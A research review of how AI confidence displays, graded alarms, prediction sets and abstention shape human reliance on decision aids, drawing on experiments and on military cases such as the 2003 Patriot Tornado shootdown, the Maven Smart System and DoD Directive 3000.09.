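The benefit may also have come from following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw uncertainty and 2 of the 150 who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, so almost everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. The researchers report overall accuracy, which rises when people follow the AI more often if the AI is much more accurate than they are. In a second experiment, with 600 people, it made no significant difference whether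 the display showed a single probability or a range, or used a needle or dots.

### Experience with the AI

People also judge an AI by its record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the effects of a model's stated overall accuracy, the accuracy people observed, and its confidence in each prediction. Later papers describe the results differently. Nizri and colleagues write that confidence had little effect on trust, and that stated and observed accuracy had more. Behzad and colleagues write that confidence significantly affected people's trust and willingness to follow the model. Poelitz and colleagues report that confidence affected whether people believed a prediction, but that observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. These accounts may be compatible, because a confidence score can make someone doubt one prediction without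 changing their opinion of the model.

Experience can even lead people to trust an AI more when its stated confidence is low. One group in the experiment by Li and Steyvers had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. In the first ten trials, people accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 51% of its right ones. By the last ten, they accepted 35% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

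But 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern, which the researchers counted as learned if someone scored above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials. By the end, these people gave the confidence figure almost no weight. They had learned that high confidence did not mean the answer was right, but not that the answer was usually wrong. This happened even though the conditions favoured learning, since people got feedback after every trial and had no useful evidence of their own to weigh against the figure.

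### Committing to an answer first

In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, teams agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence figures and explanations of two AI agents, and could then change their answer. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an AI agent chosen at random.

When their own answer was wrong, teams seldom failed to adopt a correct answer from an AI. But when another AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The teams could also have been sensibly following the majority, since two of the three answers agreed. A team that always did so would have kept its wrong answer every time. To show bias, the researchers would also need to know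 how often teams were right when one AI agreed with them.

Confidence figures had little influence on the teams' choices. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions and noted why they chose each answer. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the team's own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence figures for only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, so the teams were wise to give the figures little weight. One team rejected an answer it shared with an AI that was 95% confident, because another AI, which was 80% confident and turned out to be right, had cited the wording of the question.

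### Deciding before there is time to read

Most of these experiments let people take their time, and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy made participants wait ten seconds before submitting a prediction. The quiz also had a fast phase, in which the first player to press a buzzer had to answer at once. An AI teammate could buzz without showing anyone its answer or confidence, so the human players had to decide beforehand whether to mute it.

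The teams relied mainly on the AI's recent accuracy when deciding whether to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, and that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost points. The tournament had no slower version of this task, so the study does not show how much the lack of time mattered. But a confidence figure shown with the answer cannot help an operator who must decide beforehand whether to let the AI act.

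### Borrowed confidence

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. In the experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and the effect could persist after they stopped working with it. This made most users' self-confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Suppose an operator judges 85% of boxes correctly in a desert where the aid judges only 60% correctly. If the aid's low confidence figures make the operator less confident too, they may ask for unnecessary second looks.

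Lower self-confidence can be justified. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people answered medical questions with help from a language model. Their average confidence in their own answers was 4.25 out of 5 with no uncertainty information, 4.09 with one uncertainty figure for the whole response, and 3.96 with a figure for each step of the reasoning. Their accuracy did not change significantly and was only about 65%, so some of them may have had good reason to be less confident. Lower confidence also improved the calibration of the novices who judged blood cells.

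### When the figure is wrong

In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, three AIs were equally accurate but expressed different levels of confidence. People adopted the underconfident AI's advice 40% of the time, the calibrated AI's 57% of the time and the overconfident AI's 70% of the time. People rated their trust in the AI about the same in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference.

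The people with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem less often than they would have by guessing among the three possible answers (underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident). This is not surprising, because they had none of the feedback provided in the second experiment. Even someone who learned every outcome would need about 84 cases before the ten-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy was twice the standard error.

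The overconfident AI that Li and Steyvers used was much easier to correct for. It typically showed about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so people could learn to accept only answers above about 75%. When users get feedback, inflated confidence figures that separate right answers from wrong ones are therefore less harmful than figures that separate them poorly.

Li and colleagues added warnings and feedback in their second experiment. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, and average trust in the underconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.0. Trust in the well-calibrated AI hardly differed between the experiments, even though its users also had feedback in the second, so feedback alone does not explain the loss of trust.

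The drop in trust was unjustified, because the AI was still right 70% of the time. People with the underconfident AI had reason to follow it more, because its accuracy was higher than its stated confidence. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the AI was less reliable in general. A more useful warning would explain how to correct the figure, for example "when this system shows 60%, it is right about 70% of the time". Better still, the developers could correct the figure before displaying it.

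### Telling right from wrong or just relying less

Two of the 2026 studies of language models report how often people accepted right and wrong outputs. The gap between the two rates shows how well people told them apart:

| What people saw | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer, no uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| With uncertainty for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 |
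| With uncertainty for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| With uncertainty for each word | 89% | 57% | 31 |
| Puzzle move, original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| With a precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, hedges on moves known to be wrong | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |

In the medical study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people each answered eight questions, and the model was right on half of them. Marking the uncertainty of each word made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so they relied on the model more without getting better at spotting its errors. The gap was smallest with one figure for the whole answer, but the gaps did not differ significantly. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

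People who saw an uncertainty figure for each reasoning step searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They checked 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. The figures may therefore have saved people some unnecessary searches. But people who saw them still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so checking more selectively did not lead to better decisions.

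The study does not isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The figures for words came from the model's token probabilities, while those for the whole answer and the reasoning steps were the model's own stated confidence. Confidence in the whole answer was shown as a bar, in the reasoning steps as a diagram and in the words as red shading. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is old by late 2026, and a newer one might give more informative figures.

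The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues found clearer differences. A precise description of the piece the AI had chosen reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without changing how often people accepted right ones. People could check the description against their own instruction, as an operator can check an aid's reasons against the picture. Acceptance of wrong moves fell further when the researchers added hedges to those moves only.

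Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty mostly made people rely on the model less. When a correct move carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The model's uncertainty was also a poor guide to its mistakes when several pieces looked alike. Adding similar pieces raised its error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its uncertainty, because it tended to choose a wrong piece with almost as much confidence as the right one. Decoys cause a similar problem for a target detector.

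Whether general caution helps depends on how often the AI is right. Only 36% of the moves in the puzzle study were right, so rejecting more of them improved people's decisions almost regardless of which ones they rejected. The rates in the table imply that 42% of decisions were correct with the original messages and 54% with the hedges based on the model's uncertainty. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates as before, 68% of decisions would have been correct with the original messages, 58% with those hedges and 71% with a precise description alone.

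### Admitting doubt and keeping trust

When an AI expresses doubt, people immediately accept fewer of its answers, as they did with the underconfident AI in the photograph experiment. This is useful if the additional answers they reject are mainly wrong, but otherwise it does harm.

Any benefit to trust comes later, when the AI makes a mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid's figures are accurate and a 20% chance that it is only guessing, so that it is right half the time whatever figure it shows. By Bayes' rule, one outcome changes the 80% as follows:

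| Figure shown | If the answer proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 29% |
| 60% | 83% | 76% |

An error made at 95% displayed confidence is strong evidence against the aid. An error at 60% is weaker evidence, because that figure already implies errors in about 40% of cases. Displaying uncertainty therefore builds trust a little more slowly but protects it after an error, provided that most errors occur when displayed confidence is low. If an aid shows 60% on many easy cases and is then wrong at 95%, operators trust it less and are less willing to accept its advice.

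In weather research, people trusted forecasts with numerical probabilities more than single-value forecasts. There is less evidence about AI advice. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, by Klingbeil's team, people's reliance on the AI fell less than their trust ratings. A drop in ratings after an error may therefore exaggerate how much people will stop using the system and may hide that they still rely on it too much.

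A single session is usually too short to show whether the later benefit of admitting doubt outweighs the immediate drawback. The median session took about 9 minutes in the experiment by Li and Steyvers and about 24 in the puzzle study. If answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, a user who sees ten of them has a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. Without feedback, the user may not notice a mistake that does occur. In such a study, an AI that is always confident can look better simply because the session ends before its mistakes affect trust.

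Trust also changes with use. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, that people adjust their trust less as they gain experience with a stable system, and that trust can lag well behind a change in reliability. They note that most studies either measure trust only once or use a system whose reliability stays constant. An operator who has worked with a detector for months may barely react when a software update makes its figures less accurate. To find out whether an AI protects trust by admitting doubt, researchers would have to follow the same people through several mistakes, let them stop using the AI, and change its reliability partway through.

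### From online volunteers to trained operators

Some of these results should apply to operators too, because they come from limits in the available information rather than the volunteers' lack of skill. Even a well-trained operator cannot use a confidence figure to make better decisions if they have nothing better to rely on when the aid is unsure. And no one can detect a small miscalibration from a few outcomes.

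The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to operators. The volunteers worked on unfamiliar questions for small payments. In the 2020 experiment, they gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one, regardless of the kind of mistake. Operators usually have reason to weigh false alarms and misses differently, and may have written rules about when to report. They can also learn where an aid fails and may have information it lacks, which gives a confidence figure more chance to help.

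The quiz players are a closer comparison, because they knew their task well and competed under real conditions. When two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the last round, although they chose new AI teammates before each round and may simply have picked better ones. Expert teams did not always rely on the AIs well. One of the strongest teams tended to reject good advice, while a weaker team accepted too much bad advice. In a unit with both kinds of operator, the same display could help one kind and harm the other, with little change in average performance. The unit could check for this by recording each operator's first answer, the confidence figure shown, the final decision and the outcome.

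## Graded alerts, option sets and abstention

A confidence figure helps only operators who have time to read it and take it into account. A designer can instead use the machine's confidence to decide what the screen shows and when. The system can give a weaker alarm in doubtful cases, prompt operators who seem to rely on it too much, list several possible answers, or hand the case to a person.

### Alarms with a middle level

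An ordinary alarm is either on or off. If designers make it over-sensitive to avoid misses, false alarms can become so common that people respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A likelihood alarm adds a level between silence and full alarm by comparing the sensor score with two thresholds instead of one. It might show yellow for "possible fault" and red for "fault".

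In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. They concluded that the alarms could improve performance on both tasks and did not necessarily demand more attention.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did two tasks at once. With an ordinary alarm, 43% of the alarms were true and people answered about 70% of them. A graded version split the same alerts into red alarms (88% true), of which people answered 99%, and yellow warnings (29% true), of which they answered 31%. People also did better on the other task with the graded version.

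The 2014 paper's own experiment added a third level. Its 44 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant and decided whether to repair containers that the alarm flagged. They had practised with feedback, and they knew how often each level was right. The last two columns follow from the response rates, because the students had nothing but the alarm to go on:

| Alert levels | Alerts answered | Real faults ignored (of 29) | Needless repairs |
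|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 | 13 | 22 |
| Two | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 12 | 10 |
| Three | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

The graded alarms significantly reduced needless repairs but did not significantly change the number of ignored faults. This time they did not help with the other task.

The third level may have helped only because students stopped responding to yellow warnings. Both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so the best rule was to respond to a level only if at least half its alerts were true. That rule leads to about 17 mistakes with two or three levels. An ordinary alarm that goes off only at amber or above also leads to about 17 if people always respond to it. Wiczorek and colleagues likewise suspect that the students treated yellow like green.

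This becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss were nine times as bad, the threshold for acting would be a 10% chance of a fault, and people should have answered every yellow warning. Assuming people in the earlier experiment could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level, they ignored about 30% of the flagged faults with the ordinary alarm and 36% with the graded one. A middle level therefore needs its own required response, such as a quick look at the camera, so that operators do not treat it as optional.

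### Cues that appear only when needed

A timed cue depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the machine's state. The method in Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) requires knowing whether the machine or the user is more likely to do the current task correctly. It infers the user's view from their behaviour, because a user who leaves a task to the machine presumably thinks the machine is better at it. The method counts this choice as overtrust if the user would do better, and counts doing the task manually as undertrust if the machine would do better.

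The researchers tested the method for overtrust with a simulated drone that inspected a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could study the picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, and 50% of the time after that. A gauge on the screen showed the drop. A cue appeared when someone chose the automatic inspection during the storm after having already done so at one of the two previous checkpoints. Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time, which left 116:

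| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue did not change their behaviour significantly, despite the gauge and the thunder. The message "This choice might not be a good idea" was the only cue that led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time. At that rate, a rise in manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%, which is close to what happened.

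The gauge failed, whereas pilots in the icing experiment made good use of a continually updated display. Okamura and Yamada suggest that participants needed more time to connect the gauge with the drone's performance. Participants also never learned the correct answers, so they could not easily see that the drone had got worse.

The message may have worked because it practically told people what to do. That helps only if the system is right about who is better at the task. The researchers arranged this in advance, but a system in the field would have to estimate both success rates, and a mistaken cue could push the user towards the worse choice, as wrong commands did to pilots in icing conditions. The cue also comes too late if the first bad choice causes the accident.

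*Adaptive Attention Allocation Support*, a study of help for naval operators by van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen, cites evidence that the benefits of support depend heavily on how readily the system steps in. A learning algorithm could decide when to do so. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes one by Noti and Chen that showed people advice about the risk posed by released defendants only when it predicted that the advice would help. Noti and Chen found that this improved decisions, but by Henrique and Santos's scoring, people averaged 57.5 points out of 100 with selective advice and 57.8 when they always saw the advice after giving their own answer.

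Henrique and Santos built an algorithm that marks whether to trust the person's answer or the AI's in each case. It uses the case and both answers to estimate the best answer, then learns from the outcome. They ran it on stored data from three earlier studies. In one, 21 endoscopists had made 8,619 diagnoses of growths in the bowel. The doctors were right 85% of the time with the AI's help, the AI alone was right 87% of the time, and the algorithm 96%.

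Those records covered only 504 growths, so each appeared about 17 times, and the algorithm may have partly learned to recognize growths it had already received feedback on. It also needs the correct answer immediately after each decision, which is rarely possible on a mission. No live user has seen its marks, so the result does not show that people would follow them.

### Lists of possible answers

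Conformal prediction lists every label that the machine cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. Suppose developers accept an error rate of 20% and have nine labelled images that the detector did not train on. They note the softmax share that the detector gave the true label in each image: 97%, 94%, 90%, 85%, 78%, 65%, 48%, 22% and 9%. They calculate (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 8 and use the eighth-highest share, 22%, as the cut-off.

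For each new image, the display lists every label with a share of at least 22%. The shape at the edge of the wood had shares of 62% for vehicle, 25% for shed and 13% for boulder, so the operator sees "vehicle or shed". For a clear picture with 95% for vehicle, the operator sees only "vehicle". If the developers accepted an error rate of only 10%, the cut-off would be the ninth share, 9%, and the display would list all three labels for the shape at the edge of the wood.

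The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, the share of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, which puts the true label on the list. This holds even if the softmax shares are badly calibrated, though poor shares make the lists longer.

The 80% is an average over many images and many possible sets of test images. With one set of nine test images, the true rate could easily be 68% or 92%; with 1,000, it would usually be within 2.5 points of 80%. The rate can also be higher over desert than over woodland. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that some applied papers wrongly call the guarantee "personalized", as if it applied to the case in front of the user.

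The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) designed lists to contain the true label 95% of the time. When they altered the images with blur, frost or snow, the lists grew much longer but contained the true label only about 80% of the time. A list also cannot include an object outside the detector's classes, such as a tent.

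Lists of possible answers can improve people's accuracy. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) had 450 people name objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identify emotions in online comments, or classify names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three labels, and some saw conformal lists. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. People with conformal lists were the most accurate on all three tasks. On emotions, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw three labels.

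The lists did not reliably save time. People with conformal lists were fastest on two tasks, but the difference from having no help was significant on only one. On the third task, people without help were fastest. The lists helped most when they contained a single label, which gives the user about the same information as a confident answer. On two of the tasks, people with lists were less accurate than the model's top answer alone, which was right 67% of the time on the emotion task.

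Long lists are harder to use. The 600 people recruited by Zhang and colleagues labelled images from 1,000 possible classes. On easy altered images, people who saw only the model's top answer were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for those with conformal lists. On hard altered images, the lists did better than the model's other suggestions:

| Average length of list | No help | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal list |
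|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The comparison favours the lists because the researchers defined "hard" by how badly the model did. The model's top answer was right on at most one in ten of these images, while the lists contained the right label for nine in ten. Overall, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the lists. Lists may also include labels that an expert would find implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the labels that several experts gave each image, and found that the lists reliably covered the true class but often added unlikely ones.

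A system can also accept only answers on its list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could overrule it. But whenever the correct answer is missing from the list, the restriction forces a mistake, even on someone who would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts mistakes forced on people who would have been right alone as harm, and shows that designers have to trade accuracy against it. It would be hard to justify restricting a soldier who can see a tent or knows that a friendly convoy is due.

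### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A list with several labels can also signal that more information is needed. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer, recommends that doctors treat an ambiguous list as a sign that the tests are inconclusive, and that they monitor the patient more closely or order more tests instead of changing the treatment.

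Abstention goes a step further. The system gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold and passes the case to a person, who sees the image without a label. The threshold determines how much work the person gets. Suppose a detector produces 200 boxes an hour with accurate confidence figures: 100 boxes at 98%, 50 at 90%, 30 at 75% and 20 at 55%. The operator needs 30 seconds for each box:

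| Boxes handed over | Operator's time per hour | Errors among the other boxes | All errors, operator 70% right | All errors, operator 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Below 60% | 10 min | 14.5 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| Below 80% | 25 min | 7 | 22 | 12 |
| Below 95% | 50 min | 2 | 32 | 12 |

As with following an aid selectively, the benefit depends on how accurate the operator is on the boxes that are hard for the machine. An operator who is right 70% of the time should get only the boxes at 55%. In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help also did worse on the items for which the model produced long lists, so a threshold based on an operator's average accuracy over all cases would be too optimistic.

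The workload also changes with conditions. If haze lowers the detector's confidence so that 120 boxes an hour fall below 80%, the operator has 60 minutes of work per hour instead of 25. The system could instead hand over only the 50 least certain boxes each hour, which keeps the workload steady. More doubtful boxes then go through unchecked in haze, and the display should show this.

Showing the operator the machine's best guesses does not always help. On the hard images with the longest lists of possible answers, people without help did as well as those with a list and better than those who saw the model's top answers, so Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases. But on the hard images with shorter lists, people without help did much worse than those with a list. A designer could try showing the list only when it is short. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026)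 studies when to disclose such lists, using recorded answers from people who labelled 1,200 images.

Operators who see only the hard cases may assume the rest are safe. With the threshold at 80%, the machine still makes seven errors an hour among the 150 boxes it keeps, or 56 in an eight-hour shift. Operators would also never see decoys that get high confidence figures. And if they rarely see an ordinary case, they may lose their sense of what one looks like.

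A remedy is to have the operator also check a random sample of the boxes the machine marked with high confidence, as a unit does when it checks its confidence figures in use. Checking ten an hour takes five minutes and finds an error about once every two hours. If decoys raised the error rate among these boxes to 20%, the operator would find about two errors an hour and have reason to distrust the unchecked boxes.

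### Which method suits which task

| | Time the operator needs | Number of items | When a miss is very costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded alarm | Seconds, if each level has a set response | Many | People may ignore the middle level |
| Timed cue | Enough for several similar decisions | One repeated choice | Too late for the first mistake |
| List of labels | Long enough to read and compare them | Few | Useful if the dangerous label is on the list |
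| Abstention | Long enough to judge the case afresh | Many, if few are doubtful | Confident errors go unseen |

A driver with seven seconds to take over has no time to read a list or assess the scene from scratch, so a graded alarm or a light at the edge of vision suits them better. An analyst who handles 200 boxes an hour gains more from abstention, and the machine could show a short list of options for each box it hands over. Timed cues suit someone who repeatedly chooses between using the machine and working manually, and they can be combined with any of the other methods.

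Where a miss would be disastrous, the system should decide which cases to hand to the operator by the probability of the dangerous label, the same number that players needed in the missile game. Suppose the detector gives a box an 85% probability of being a shed and 15% of being a vehicle. A system that abstains below 80% confidence would let the box through as a shed, and so would one that lists only labels above 22%. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, so the operator should see the box with the label "possible vehicle".

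## What fielded military systems show and what the rules require

Most of the evidence on confidence displays comes from simulators and online experiments. Armed forces publish little about the displays on weapons in use, but accident inquiries sometimes describe what a crew saw before firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming directly towards them. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic identification query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

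The summary describes the symbol but doesn't mention a confidence figure beside it or whether anyone had told the crew how often such symbols were wrong. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

The system's criteria for the symbol were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

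Broad criteria catch more missiles, but where missiles are rare, most of the missile symbols may be false. Suppose Patriot batteries track 5,000 friendly flights. One aircraft in 100 has a faulty identification transponder, and one in ten of those descends in a way that fits the criteria, which produces five false missile symbols. If the enemy fires one missile, only one of the six symbols is correct. As with the "unknown" reply from the rifle aid, the share of correct symbols depends on what is in the area as well as on the equipment.

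A confidence figure might not have saved the Tornado. If the software had based the figure on how well the track fitted the criteria, it would have been high, because the Tornado met them all. Even a correct figure, a one in six chance that the track was a missile, could have justified firing if the crew had to choose at once and failing to stop a missile was nine times as bad as a mistaken shot. But the crew could have waited a little, and the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Knowing that the symbol was often wrong would have given the crew a reason to use more of the minute they had.

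The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because the software already used the lack of a reply to classify a track as a missile. Anyone who treated it as separate confirmation of the missile symbol would have counted the same evidence twice.

Several other failures contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the full airspace picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification modes the inquiry discusses. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The published return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and the rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft the system had misclassified.

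The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said the transponder's failure led to the misidentification and the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. These findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow inadequate rules.

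The inquiry's clearest lesson about displays is that they should show when equipment has failed. The board found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted transponder would have prevented the attack, but the aircraft's crew did not know the transponder had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure and a check with a control authority after take-off. None of the recommendations in the summary involves showing how uncertain a classification is, though most concern British equipment and procedures.

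New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, killing its pilot. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, so such misidentifications are not limited to 2003-era equipment.

### Boxes in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and mark them on the user's screen with labeled yellow boxes. People are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a detected target and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft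 or other weapon that could strike it. The user can also order the strike and watch the result in the same software.

CSIS drew on public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that builds the software. It does not mention confidence scores or a detection threshold in its published account, so readers cannot tell whether users see a score on every box, see one only when they click, or see only the boxes that passed a cut-off.

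Designers can let the operator set the confidence threshold, as some civilian drone software does. FlytBase's *AI-R Model Switching and Confidence Control* describes a slider that sets how confident the AI must be, from 0% to 100%, before it labels an object. An operator who has moved the slider at least knows that the screen leaves out detections below the threshold.

If the threshold is hidden, a user can't tell how much it leaves out. Suppose a detector finds 500 shapes that could be vehicles and scores them accurately: 40 at 95%, 60 at 70%, 100 at 40% and 300 at 10%. On average, 150 of them are vehicles. The screen depends heavily on the threshold:

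| Threshold | Boxes shown | Boxes without a vehicle | Vehicles not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 112 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| 30% | 200 | 80 | 30 |

If someone raises the threshold from 50% to 80%, the number of boxes falls from 100 to 40, and a user who doesn't know about the change may think 60 vehicles have left. At 50%, careful users could remove the 20 false boxes by checking the labels, but nothing on the screen would lead them to the 70 missing vehicles.

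A hidden threshold is most dangerous when users take the absence of a box to mean that nothing is there. Before a strike, planners need to know whether civilians are nearby. A 50% threshold may be reasonable for finding vehicles, but it would hide a shape with a 30% chance of being a person. The threshold for showing possible people should be far lower because missing a civilian is so serious.

The scores can also get lost as a detection passes from one person to the next. Suppose a box has a 62% chance of containing a vehicle, and the analyst who checks it approves 90% of the boxes that contain vehicles and half of those that do not. After approval, the chance is about 75%. If the next screen shows only a validated target, the person choosing the weapon cannot see that there is still about a 25% chance that the box contains no vehicle.

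A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. But a pattern that depends on several detections all being right is less certain than any one of them, and a model that receives the detections without their confidence scores can't account for this.

CSIS reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, so accuracy figures from that time are a poor guide to the current version. It also says the software can speed up decisions without loss of judgement, but its evidence is mainly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for example, a team of about 20 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. To support the claim about judgement, CSIS would need error rates for the approved targets.

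### Human approval at speed

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because many people could work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets before the war began.

The question of speed came up in Congress on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control as a concern. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes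 and a university, and none represented the Defense Department or Palantir.

Experiments give some reason to take this concern seriously. In laboratory combat-identification studies, people made every final decision but still often used the aid's information badly. The military could measure how well human approval works in Maven. If analysts approve 99% of the boxes, the detector may be very accurate or the analysts may have stopped checking. Supervisors could tell which in exercises by mixing in 100 boxes they know are false. Analysts are providing a real check if they reject 90 of these, but not if they reject ten. Supervisors could repeat the test at different speeds to find out how much time a useful check takes.

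### Status and confidence in the US directive

The main American rule on weapon displays is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

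The directive requires the operator's interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, to "provide transparent feedback on system status", and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Status feedback, such as "Radar on, link to headquarters down, identification codes not loaded", describes the state of the system, whereas a confidence display, such as "Missile, 70%", gives the probability that one classification is right. A display could report every component's status accurately and still show a doubtful track with the same symbol as a certain one.

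The directive does not explicitly require systems to show operators how confident they are. One could argue that the interface rules imply this duty, because their stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about attacking targets, and an operator who can't tell a strong identification from a weak one is not well informed. However, the directive does not define "system status", so a manufacturer could reasonably claim to comply without displaying any probabilities. When the directive uses the word "confidence", it means the assurance that testing should provide before the military uses a weapon.

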